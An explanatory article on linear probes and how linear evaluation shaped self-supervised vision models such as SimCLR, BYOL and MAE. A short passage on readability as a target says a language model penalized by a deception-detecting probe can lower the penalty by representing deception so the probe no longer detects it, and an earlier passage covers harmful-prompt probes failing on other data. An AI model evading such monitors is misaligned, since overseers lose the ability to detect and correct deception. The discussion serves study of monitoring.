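# Optimizing representations to be linearly readable

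## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries in easily readable form. Probes began as a tool for examining networks without changing them. Researchers now also choose, train or constrain networks so that probes work well on them.

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the vector of these activations is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The encoder is the part of the network that computes this representation.

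Training sets the weights in those sums by changing them in many small steps to lower a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples. This loss depends only on the final output. The representations in the intermediate layers are a side effect of training, and probes are one way to find out what they contain.

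### Fitting and testing a probe

For a yes-or-no question, the probe computes the score

w·h + b

where h is the representation, w is a vector with one weight for each activation, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, adds b, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Geometrically, it cuts the space of representations in two with one flat boundary. A question with several possible answers needs one such score per answer, and a function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. To predict a quantity instead of a category, the researcher fits a linear regression.

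*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, describes a setup with two parts. The first is a model with its own task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The second is a dataset that pairs inputs with some other property, such as the part of speech of each word. The researcher runs this dataset through the model, records the activations at one layer, and finds the w and b that best predict the property from them. The model's weights do not change. Finding w and b is easy because the cross-entropy of a linear classifier is a convex function of them, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

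A linear probe on a wide layer has enough weights to memorize quirks of its training examples, so researchers report its accuracy on labeled examples held out from training. This guards against memorization, but a probe can still score well by using a pattern that gives away the label throughout the dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that detect malicious prompts to language models. One probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, scored 99.6% on held-out prompts from the same dataset as its training examples, but only 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of malicious prompts. The probe may have learned the wording typical of one dataset and very little about harm.

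A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. In Belinkov's example, an accuracy of 87.8% could be high or low, depending on what a probe would get from a simpler representation or from a network with random weights. Probes on random networks do surprisingly well. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check, called a control task. They scrambled the labels so that a probe could predict them only by memorizing, fit the probe again, and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference tended to stay large for linear probes but often did not for more flexible ones, which suggests that part of the flexible probes' accuracy came from the probes and not from the representation.

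### What probes were for

The earliest probing studies that Belinkov identifies date from 2015, when language researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that each represent one word) to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for image-recognition networks and called their linear classifiers "probes". They wanted to observe every layer of a deep network at once, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points. They prevented the probes' errors from adjusting the network's weights, so that the probes would measure the network without changing it.

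Their best-known measurement is on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error then fell at almost every layer, to 94% at the first layer they probed, 51% about three-quarters of the way through, and 31% at the last. The training loss did not require this pattern. It only pushes the final layer to make the categories linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them.

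Probes can also find faults in a network. Alain and Bengio deliberately built an untrainable 128-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits, then made it trainable by adding a shortcut past the first half. The loss fell as expected, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, which the loss alone would not have revealed. In a smaller, untrained digit-recognition network, probe error dropped from 8% at the input to 2% after a few layers of random weights, which shows why baselines matter.

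### Information that is present and information a reader can use

Each layer of ResNet-50 computes its activations only from the previous layer's, so it cannot contain more information about the image than the previous layer did. Yet the probes kept improving in later layers. A very small example shows how both can be true.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label is 1 when exactly one input is 1. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR.

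| x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No linear classifier on x₁ and x₂ gets all four right. Its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, would have to be positive at (0,1) and (1,0), so w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The score would also have to be zero or less at (0,0) and (1,1), so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first sum. A linear classifier can get three right. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is wrong only at (1,1).

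Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate lets the linear classifier label all four inputs correctly, because the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is positive exactly when the label is 1. The product adds no information about the input, since it can be computed from x₁ and x₂. The classifier now succeeds because the multiplication has already been done.

Mutual information, the standard measure of information, does not capture this improvement. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is one bit with or without the product, because x₁ and x₂ completely determine the label. More generally, no function t can give the processed input t(X) more mutual information with a label Y than X itself has, a theorem called the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference between information and readability by comparing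 a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. Fix a class V of permitted readers, each of which takes an input and returns probabilities for the possible values of Y. Charge a reader −log p whenever it gave probability p to the value that occurred. Let Hᵥ(Y | X) be the lowest average charge that any reader in V can achieve when it sees X, and Hᵥ(Y) the lowest when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

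Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible reader, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of error, it becomes the total variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy therefore estimates usable information for linear readers, as well as its data allow. This estimate is also practical. Xu and colleagues proved that for linear regressions of bounded size, the error from using a finite sample shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors.

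On XOR, usable information separates the representations with and without the product more sharply than accuracy did. Without the product, the linear reader with the lowest average log loss ignores both inputs and always assigns probability one-half. Its loss is one bit per example, the same as it would be without seeing the inputs, so the usable information is zero. The classifier that gets three out of four right has a higher average loss because it is confidently wrong on the fourth. With the product added, a linear reader can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is the full bit.

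Computation can increase usable information by doing work that the reader can't do. An unrestricted reader gains nothing from receiving t(X), since it could have applied t itself. A linear reader of t(X) is equivalent to a reader of X that first applies t and then takes a weighted sum, and that combination may not belong to V. Encryption is the extreme case, and Xu and colleagues use it as their main example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but this measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing time. A realistic reader can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. The layers of a network have a similar but milder effect. This resolves the ResNet-50 paradox, since the information that a linear reader can use goes up with depth even though total information can't.

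A probe result therefore depends on both the representation and the class of probes used to read it. According to Belinkov, some researchers argue that anyone who wants to know how much information a representation holds should use the most powerful probe available. Others prefer linear probes because a powerful probe may do a computation that the network doesn't. The two kinds of probe measure different things. A failed linear probe shows that the property is not encoded along a direction in the representation, but the property may still be encoded nonlinearly.

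### Scores, decodability and reliance

Accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates "yes" from "no", so many studies that use probes as detectors instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.0. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC does not reflect how rare positives are. A detector that catches 90% of positives and raises false alarms on 5% of negatives has a fairly high AUROC, but if only one case in a thousand is positive, over 98% of its alarms will be false.

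A concept is decodable from a representation if a newly fitted probe of a stated kind can recover it. Reliance is the degree to which the model's output depends on the concept. Neither implies the other. If a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the output equals h₁, a probe can read h₂ perfectly even though the model does not use it. Conversely, a network that computes XOR in its last layers depends entirely on a property that no linear probe could recover from its first layers. Experiments have shown that larger models also contain decodable concepts that they do not use. To test for reliance, a researcher has to alter or erase the concept in the representation and check whether the output changes.

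### How readability becomes a target

Alain and Bengio ended by wondering what would happen if someone trained a network so that certain layers were useless to linear classifiers. They noted that the probe would then no longer just take a measurement, like a thermometer, but would feed "a strange kind of signal back to the model." Most work that treats readability as a goal tries to make representations more useful to linear classifiers, and there are several places to intervene.

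The mildest way to optimize for linear readability is selection. Researchers train many versions of a network, fit a probe to each, and keep the design with the best score. The probe doesn't affect the training of any single network, but it determines which designs are kept. This is common in self-supervised learning, where a network trains on unlabeled data with a task built from the data itself, and where the training loss is often a poor guide to how useful the result will be. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a statistic that predicts probe accuracy without labels, which engineers can use to choose training settings.

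A designer can train a representation to be linearly readable by adding a linear classifier's error to the training loss. The total loss is the task loss plus λ times the probe loss, where λ sets the weight of the probe loss relative to the task loss. Training then adjusts the encoder as well as the classifier. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with Pythia-160M, a small language model, to keep chosen input words decodable. Newly fitted probes then reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 on sets of 8 and 64 words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the added term.

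Designers can also constrain the network's units, for example by requiring each unit in some layer to represent a concept people have named, or by allowing only a few units to be active at a time. Readability then depends partly on how the network is built, and the network has to perform its task using only what these units can express.

Finally, developers can use a probe's score to change a model's behavior. If a probe appears to detect deception, they can penalize a language model during training whenever the probe fires. The model can lower that penalty either by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way the probe no longer detects.

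## How linear evaluation selected the designs of self-supervised vision models

Computer vision is the field where researchers have relied most on probes to choose between designs. Training on unlabeled images produces no classification accuracy to compare, so researchers use linear evaluation. They fit a linear probe to the finished encoder and use the probe's accuracy, usually on ImageNet, as the encoder's score.

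### The protocol

Linear evaluation has four steps:

1. Pretrain an encoder on images without using their labels. The images usually come from ImageNet too.
2. Freeze the encoder's weights.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the encoder's output, this time using the ImageNet labels.
4. Report top-1 accuracy, the share of held-out images for which the classifier's first choice among the 1,000 categories is correct.

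Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) describe a typical linear evaluation in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. Their standard encoder, a ResNet-50, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, so a linear classifier for 1,000 categories has about 2 million weights, compared with 24 million in the encoder. They fit the classifier with cross-entropy for 80 epochs (passes through the training images), in batches of 1,024, on randomly cropped and flipped images, with no penalty on large weights. They repeat the fit with five learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and keep the classifier that does best on 10,009 training images they had set aside. They then test it on the center of each of 50,000 held-out images.

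Other groups used slightly different settings. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) followed nearly the same recipe but stopped after 40 epochs. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) trains the classifier for 100 epochs at a single learning rate, and for one type of encoder it joins the outputs of the last four layers. Such choices can change the score even when the encoder stays the same. Grill and colleagues raised their own result from 74.3% to 74.8% by changing only how they fitted the classifier. That gain of 0.5 points is small, but their improvement on the previous record was only 1.3 points.

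### Why researchers adopted it

The main argument for using a linear classifier was that it is weak. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) and *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) both argue that it can do little by itself, so its accuracy depends heavily on the features it receives.

The test also takes little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining one of Grill and colleagues' ResNet-50 encoders took about eight hours on 512 cores of Google's specialized AI chips. Linear evaluation then trains only a single layer, whereas fine-tuning, the main alternative, updates every weight in the encoder for each new task.

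A shared test also made results from different groups easier to compare. Such comparisons were hard in 2019, and *A critical analysis of self-supervision* pointed out that some groups had not released their evaluation code. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) called for comparable evaluation settings and proposed a benchmark of nine datasets and tasks. Linear accuracy on ImageNet was a simpler standard because it was a single number on a public dataset.

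### Scores from 2016 to 2025

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a network to guess the colors of grayscale photographs, choosing among 313 possible colors for each pixel. To test whether colorization also teaches a network about objects, they trained AlexNet, an older image network, on the same task, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to each of its convolutional layers. From the second layer on, these classifiers were competitive with those for rival self-supervised methods, but less accurate than those for AlexNet trained on labels. Besides this linear test, they evaluated their network by fine-tuning it to classify images, locate objects and label individual pixels.

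Researchers later moved to larger networks and reported a single score, from the encoder's final output. In 2019 Kolesnikov and colleagues evaluated a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) lists its score as 55.4%. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) had introduced CPC, which predicts the representation of one part of an image from neighboring parts. An improved version, in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019), scored much higher than rotation prediction. Chen and colleagues' SimCLR and Grill and colleagues' BYOL followed within months of each other in 2020.

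| Year | Method | Encoder | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Rotation prediction | RevNet-50, 4× width | 55.4% |
| 2019 | CPC, second version | ResNet-50 | 63.8% |
| 2019 | CPC, second version | ResNet-161 | 71.5% |
| 2020 | SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.3% |
| 2020 | SimCLR | ResNet-50, 4× width | 76.5% |
| 2020 | BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.3% |
| 2020 | BYOL | ResNet-200, 2× width | 79.6% |
| 2021 | DINO | ViT-B | 78.2% |
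| 2023 | DINOv2 | ViT-B | 83.2% |
| 2025 | Adaptive Superpixel Coding | ViT-B | 82.1% |

The ResNet-50 rows are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and differ only in training. The best score for this encoder rose by more than ten points between 2019 and 2020. Standard supervised training of a ResNet-50 reached about 76.5%, and the strongest supervised recipe that Grill and colleagues cite reached 78.9%.

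The last three rows use a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. Their scores come from *Representation Learning with Adaptive Superpixel Coding* (2025), which compares its own method with the two versions of DINO. The comparison is loose. The paper lists BYOL at 78.6% on the same transformer, exactly the score Grill and colleagues reported for a wide ResNet. The training data also differ, since DINOv2 used a carefully filtered image collection and the 2025 method used unfiltered video frames.

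### Augmentations, width and training time

SimCLR starts by making two altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch. It crops each view at random, distorts its colors and sometimes blurs it. The encoder turns each view into a representation h, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter vector z. The training task is to pick out, for each view, the other view of the same image from all the views in the batch. For views i and j of the same image, the loss is

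ℓᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The sum runs over every view in the batch except i itself. The temperature τ is a setting that determines how strongly the loss depends on small differences in similarity. Take a batch of two images, and so four views. If view i has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.2 to the other two views, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is about 0.69 and the loss about 0.37. Training lowers this by pulling partners together and pushing other views apart. Methods of this kind are called contrastive.

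Chen and colleagues used linear test accuracy, which they described as "a proxy for representation quality", to compare designs for almost every part of their method. They could not judge designs by how often the network picked out the right partner. In one comparison, a version that did so 92.1% of the time scored 57.0% on linear evaluation, while another that did so 87.8% of the time scored 64.4%.

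The choice of these random alterations, called augmentations, made a large difference to the linear score. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so a network can match them by color alone and learn little about objects. Distorting the colors prevents this. Strengthening the distortion from an eighth of the standard level to the full level raised SimCLR's linear score from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.4%. Researchers who judged augmentations by supervised accuracy would therefore have rejected the ones that improved SimCLR's score.

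Wider encoders also scored higher. Doubling the width of SimCLR's ResNet-50 raised its score from 69.3% to 74.2%, and quadrupling it gave 76.5%. The gap to a supervised network of the same size shrank from seven points to about two. Widening a ResNet also gives the probe more inputs, from 2,048 at normal width to 8,192 at four times the width, so part of the gain could come from a larger probe. Grill and colleagues' results suggest that probe size doesn't explain all of the gain. Their normal-width ResNet-200 scored 77.8%, slightly more than a double-width ResNet-50 with more weights in total.

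Longer training also helped. With batches of 4,096 images, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 64.6% after 100 epochs to 68.9% after 800. Supervised training didn't benefit in the same way, as a ResNet-50 trained on labels with ordinary cropping reached 76.5% after 90 epochs and 75.8% after 1,000. Large batches mattered most in short runs, because they give the model more non-matching views to tell apart.

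BYOL removed non-matching views from training. It uses two copies of the network. The "online" copy sees one view of an image and uses a small extra network, the predictor, to predict the output that the "target" copy produces for the other view. Training adjusts only the online copy, and the target's weights are a slow moving average of the online weights. Both copies could achieve a perfect loss by giving the same output for every image, but in practice this did not happen with the full method. When Grill and colleagues removed either the predictor or the moving-average target, the linear score fell from 72.5% to 0.3% or less, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

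BYOL was also less sensitive to the choice of augmentations. With random crops alone it scored 59.4%, whereas SimCLR scored 40.3%.

### The projection head

The projection head had one of the largest effects on the linear score. In SimCLR, the head has one hidden layer and usually outputs 128 numbers. Training applies the loss to the head's output z, but afterwards the researchers discard the head and train the probe on the encoder's output h. Chen and colleagues found that training with this head raised the score by more than ten points compared with using no head, and by about three points compared with using a linear one. In a network trained with the head, a probe on h scored more than ten points higher than a probe on z.

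"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" (SimCLR) conjectures that the contrastive loss destroys useful information. Two views of an image differ in color and framing, so the loss trains the projection head's output, z, to ignore those properties, even though color or orientation may help to identify an object. Without a head, the loss would train the encoder's output, h, to ignore them too. A head can discard the information after the encoder has computed h, so h can retain it.

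To check this, Chen and colleagues trained a network with some extra alterations, then used small nonlinear classifiers to identify from h or z which alteration an image had undergone. These classifiers could use information that a linear probe would miss. With four possible rotations, where guessing gets 25%, accuracy was 67.6% from h and 25.6% from z. For detecting added noise, where guessing gets 50%, accuracy was 99.5% from h and 59.6% from z.

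Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) studied the practice more generally in *Guillotine Regularization*, their name for cutting off a network's last layers before using it on another task. They added a three-layer head to a ResNet-50, trained it with several supervised and self-supervised methods, and fitted linear probes to the encoder's output and to each layer of the head. For the self-supervised methods, ImageNet accuracy was up to about 30 points lower at the head's last layer than at the encoder's output. For the supervised methods, accuracy was highest at the head's last layer.

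The difference seems to depend on whether the training task matches the probe's task. A supervised ImageNet network trains on the same labels that the probe predicts, so its last layer is well suited to the test, while a self-supervised network trains on a different task. Consistent with this, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* that contrastive and supervised training produced similar representations in the middle layers, but that the representations diverged quickly in the last few layers as each network fitted its own objective.

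Bordes and colleagues tested the explanation with computer-rendered scenes of a 3D object on a floor under a spotlight. They controlled the object's rotation, the floor's color, and the spotlight's color and position. They trained one network on labels to predict the rotation, then fitted linear regressions to its layers to predict each property. Rotation was easiest to read at the last layer, while one of the spotlight's position angles was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. Training for rotation had made that angle harder to recover linearly at the last layer.

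They also trained a network on the same scenes with SimCLR. In this network, all the properties were easiest to read before the head, but the best layer still varied by property. It was the fourth block of the encoder for rotation and the third for the spotlight's color.

If mismatch is the cause, a better-matched training task should make the head unnecessary. Bordes and colleagues changed SimCLR so that it pulled together different images of the same ImageNet category instead of two views of the same image. The loss kept the same form, but the method now used labels, so it was no longer self-supervised. On ImageNet, the last layer of the head now gave a higher linear score than the encoder's output. In a version without labels, they paired each image with similar images found by another pretrained network. On several tasks, this reduced the advantage of removing the head.

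The usual practice of discarding the entire head suits the ImageNet test in particular. For an ordinary SimCLR network, Bordes and colleagues got the best ImageNet score at the encoder's output. The first layer of the head did better than the encoder's output on satellite photographs, rendered scenes of simple shapes, and ImageNet with only 1% of the labels. As in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, some information was easier to read at a later layer. If researchers had chosen the layer by accuracy on satellite photographs, they might have kept part of the head.

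### What is documented about selection

Published papers show that researchers selected designs by this score. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) write in *RankMe* that the settings of all existing methods of this type came from manual searches that used labels, and that researchers tuned the methods "by monitoring the supervised performance of the model at hand". Bordes and colleagues similarly attribute the removal of the head to the search for ever higher performance.

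Grill and colleagues describe a linear evaluation result as the core motivation for BYOL. A linear probe on a network with random weights reached 1.4% accuracy. They then trained a second network to predict the random network's outputs, and a probe on the second network reached 18.8%. BYOL in effect repeats this step many times with a steadily improving target.

It is harder to say how much researchers cared about the linear score for its own sake. Most of these papers also reported other tests, and the chosen designs often did well on them. BYOL's encoder beat one trained on ImageNet labels by 1.9 points at labeling every pixel in an image. In SimCLR, accuracy after fine-tuning rose almost in step with the linear score as training got longer. Researchers could have seen linear evaluation as a convenient stand-in for general usefulness, and selecting by another test might have led to many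 of the same designs. Some groups preferred fine-tuning, which Garrido and colleagues note became popular with methods that train a network to fill in hidden parts of an image.

The ImageNet score favors some choices that may not help on other tasks, such as pretraining on ImageNet images. When Grill and colleagues pretrained BYOL on photographs of places, its linear score on ImageNet was 58.5%, compared with 74.3% after pretraining on ImageNet. On a test of recognizing places, the network pretrained on places did better, scoring 53.2% compared with 51.0% for the other.

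### Predicting the score without labels

Selecting by linear evaluation requires labels, which are scarce in many of the areas where self-supervised learning would be most useful. Garrido and colleagues therefore looked for a statistic that could choose settings without them. Their measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the head's outputs make use of. It starts from a matrix with one row per image and one column per output, and computes the matrix's singular values σₖ, which measure how much the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. It then divides each by their total to get shares pₖ and computes

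RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors. Four directions with equal shares give a value of 4, and a single direction gives 1. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

This might predict a probe's accuracy because a linear classifier cannot create new directions. If the network's outputs lie along only a few directions, the classifier has too few to separate many categories. A high value is therefore necessary for good performance but does not guarantee it, since the extra directions could contain nothing useful.

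Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models trained with five methods. On average, the settings it selected gave an ImageNet score within half a point of the settings selected with labels. RankMe can only compare runs of the same method. It also assumes that accuracy at the head tracks accuracy at the encoder, because it is computed from the head's output while the probe uses the encoder's. Garrido and colleagues found that the two accuracies almost always rose together. But Bordes and colleagues, including Garrido, found ranges of settings over which accuracy at the head changed a lot and accuracy at the encoder hardly changed. In those ranges, RankMe could rank one setting above another even though their encoders are about equally accurate.

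LiDAR, the statistic by Thilak and colleagues, tries to count only useful directions. It treats each image as its own category and makes many altered copies of it, for example 50 copies of each of 1,000 images. It then compares two kinds of variation: Σ_b, the variation between the average outputs for different images, and Σ_w, the variation among copies of the same image. From these it forms the matrix

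Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

and applies RankMe's formula to the matrix's eigenvalues. A direction counts for little if copies of one image differ along it as much as different images do.

Thilak and colleagues judged RankMe and LiDAR by how closely each measure's ranking of models matched the ranking by linear probe accuracy, which they call the "oracle". They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. For SimCLR, RankMe scored 0.50 and LiDAR 0.82. For VICReg, another self-supervised method, RankMe scored 0.21 and LiDAR 0.81 at the end of training.

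The advantage was less consistent for I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representations of hidden image regions. When Thilak and colleagues sampled its settings at random, the two measures ranked the models about equally well, with 0.83 for RankMe and 0.86 for the better of two versions of LiDAR. But the model selected with RankMe had a linear score of 53.4%, compared with 66.9% for the one selected with the same version of LiDAR and 69.0% for the best model available. LiDAR can also fail badly. For VICReg networks with longer output vectors, a higher LiDAR value sometimes went with lower probe accuracy.

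Thilak and colleagues suggest that LiDAR could be part of the training loss, so that training would directly optimize a predictor of the network's linear evaluation score. They warn that this could take too much computation in its present form, because each training step would require inverting a large matrix.

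## When the linear score disagrees with other tests

Linear evaluation is a good way to choose between encoders only if the one with the higher linear score is also better at what people will use it for. Results from masked image modeling cast doubt on that assumption, because encoders trained this way often do worse than contrastive ones on linear evaluation but better after fine-tuning.

### Filling in hidden patches

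In masked image modeling, a network learns by filling in hidden parts of images. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version called MAE. It cuts each image into a grid of patches and removes 75% of them at random. The encoder, a vision transformer, receives only the remaining patches and turns each into a vector. A smaller network, the decoder, takes these vectors and placeholders for the missing patches and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels of the hidden patches. After training, researchers keep only the encoder. BEiT, a slightly earlier method, predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. The codes come from a separate network trained on 250 million images.

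MAE's loss only requires that a decoder with several nonlinear layers can reconstruct the missing pixels, whereas a contrastive loss compares whole images. The encoder can therefore represent what an object is in a form that a classifier with more layers can decode but a linear classifier cannot.

He et al. compared these methods with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, on ViT-L, a vision transformer with about 300 million weights. All scores are for ImageNet.

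| Method | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| MAE | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| BEiT | 52.1% | 85.2% |

BEiT is 25.5 points behind MoCo v3 on linear evaluation but 1.1 points ahead after fine-tuning. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoders to locate objects in photographs, BEiT and MAE both scored 53.3 on the standard measure, and MoCo v3 scored 49.3.

Several design choices had a large effect on MAE's linear score and almost none on its fine-tuned score. Deepening the decoder from one block of layers to eight raised the linear score from 65.5% to 73.5%, but the fine-tuned score only from 84.8% to 84.9%. The explanation from He et al., which resembles the one for SimCLR's projection head, is that a deep decoder lets the specialization for reconstructing pixels happen after the encoder. The decoder's depth matters less with fine-tuning, which can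 repurpose the encoder's last layers.

A design change could also raise one score and lower the other. Predicting BEiT's codes instead of raw pixels raised MAE's fine-tuned score from 84.9% to 85.3% but lowered its linear score from 73.5% to 71.6%. Kaiming He and colleagues got the best result on both tests by rescaling the pixels within each patch.

"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" tested how much nonlinear processing MAE's features needed by fine-tuning only the last few of the encoder's 24 blocks. Accuracy was 73.5% with no blocks tuned, which is linear evaluation, and 81.0% with one. Tuning four or six brought it close to full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 had the higher linear score, but MAE did better once at least one block was tuned, and led by 2.6 points with four. The paper concluded that linear evaluation misses "strong but non-linear" features.

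Extra capacity explains part of MAE's jump from 73.5% to 81.0%. One block of ViT-L has over 12 million weights, compared with about 1 million in the linear classifier, so tuning it should help almost any encoder. But MoCo v3 gained less from the same extra capacity. MAE's representation has less usable information than MoCo v3's for a linear classifier, but more for a classifier with one additional block.

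Some researchers responded by optimizing for a different test. *Evolved Hierarchical Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), which proposes a new way to choose the hidden patches, reports only modest linear scores. It describes linear and fine-tuned results as "somewhat uncorrelated" and deliberately focuses on improving the fine-tuned ones.

### Three studies of correlation

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, had found similar disagreements before MAE. Their benchmark, VTAB, has 19 classification tasks. Some use ordinary photographs, some use satellite or medical images, and some involve scene structure, such as counting objects or judging distance. They wanted encoders that could learn a new task from few labels, so they allowed only 1,000 labeled examples per task. They compared 18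 training methods on ResNet-50 or similar networks, and tried both fine-tuning and a linear classifier on each task.

An encoder pretrained on ImageNet labels averaged 65.6% with fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear classifier. The gap varied enough between methods to reverse some rankings. BigGAN's discriminator, the network trained to tell generated images from real ones, averaged 43.3% with a linear classifier, ahead of two self-supervised methods that learn how the patches of an image fit together. After fine-tuning, both of those methods were well ahead of it. The linear and fine-tuned rankings agreed least on the satellite, medical and scene-structure tasks. Zhai and colleagues called linear evaluation "a poor proxy" for the ability to learn from few examples.

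In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) found much closer agreement between linear and fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet. They trained 12 ResNets of different depths and widths with SimCLRv2, an improved SimCLR. Linear accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 79.4%, and accuracy after fine-tuning on all the labels ranged from 76.3% to 82.9%. The two scores put 62 of the 66 pairs of networks in the same order. Networks with higher linear scores had an even larger advantage when fine-tuned on only 1% of the labels, where accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 74.2%.

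The broadest of the three comparisons is by Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*. They compared 26 self-supervised models, all pretrained on ImageNet and using either a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer than ViT-L. They scored each model on ImageNet in five ways: by fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels, with a linear probe, and with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar representations. They then measured how well each ImageNet ranking predicted the models' rankings on eleven other datasets.

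Linear probes predicted best on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Nearest neighbors were almost as good, at 0.84. But these averages cover three ways of scoring models on the other datasets, two of which are linear probes and nearest neighbors. Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels best predicted which models would do best after fine-tuning on a new dataset. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a worse predictor than the linear probe, even for this purpose. Marks and colleagues found that several models had nearly the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet but quite different fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets.

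The three studies are compatible because they varied different things. Chen and colleagues changed the size and architecture of ResNets but kept one training method. A larger network tends to improve both scores, so they rise together. Zhai and colleagues kept the architecture nearly fixed and changed the training method, which can change both how much information an encoder represents and in what form. Two encoders can then be equally useful after fine-tuning but differ greatly in how linearly readable their representations are.

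The target tasks differed too. Marks and colleagues' datasets involve identifying the object or species in an image, as ImageNet does. Even among these, ImageNet scores predicted rankings less well when the images were in a different style. VTAB includes counting and distance tasks, where Zhai and colleagues found weak agreement. The comparisons also differed. Marks and colleagues used a score on ImageNet to predict scores on other datasets, whereas Zhai and colleagues compared two ways of using an encoder on the same dataset. A linear score on ImageNet could predict a linear score on bird photographs well but predict accuracy after fine-tuning poorly.

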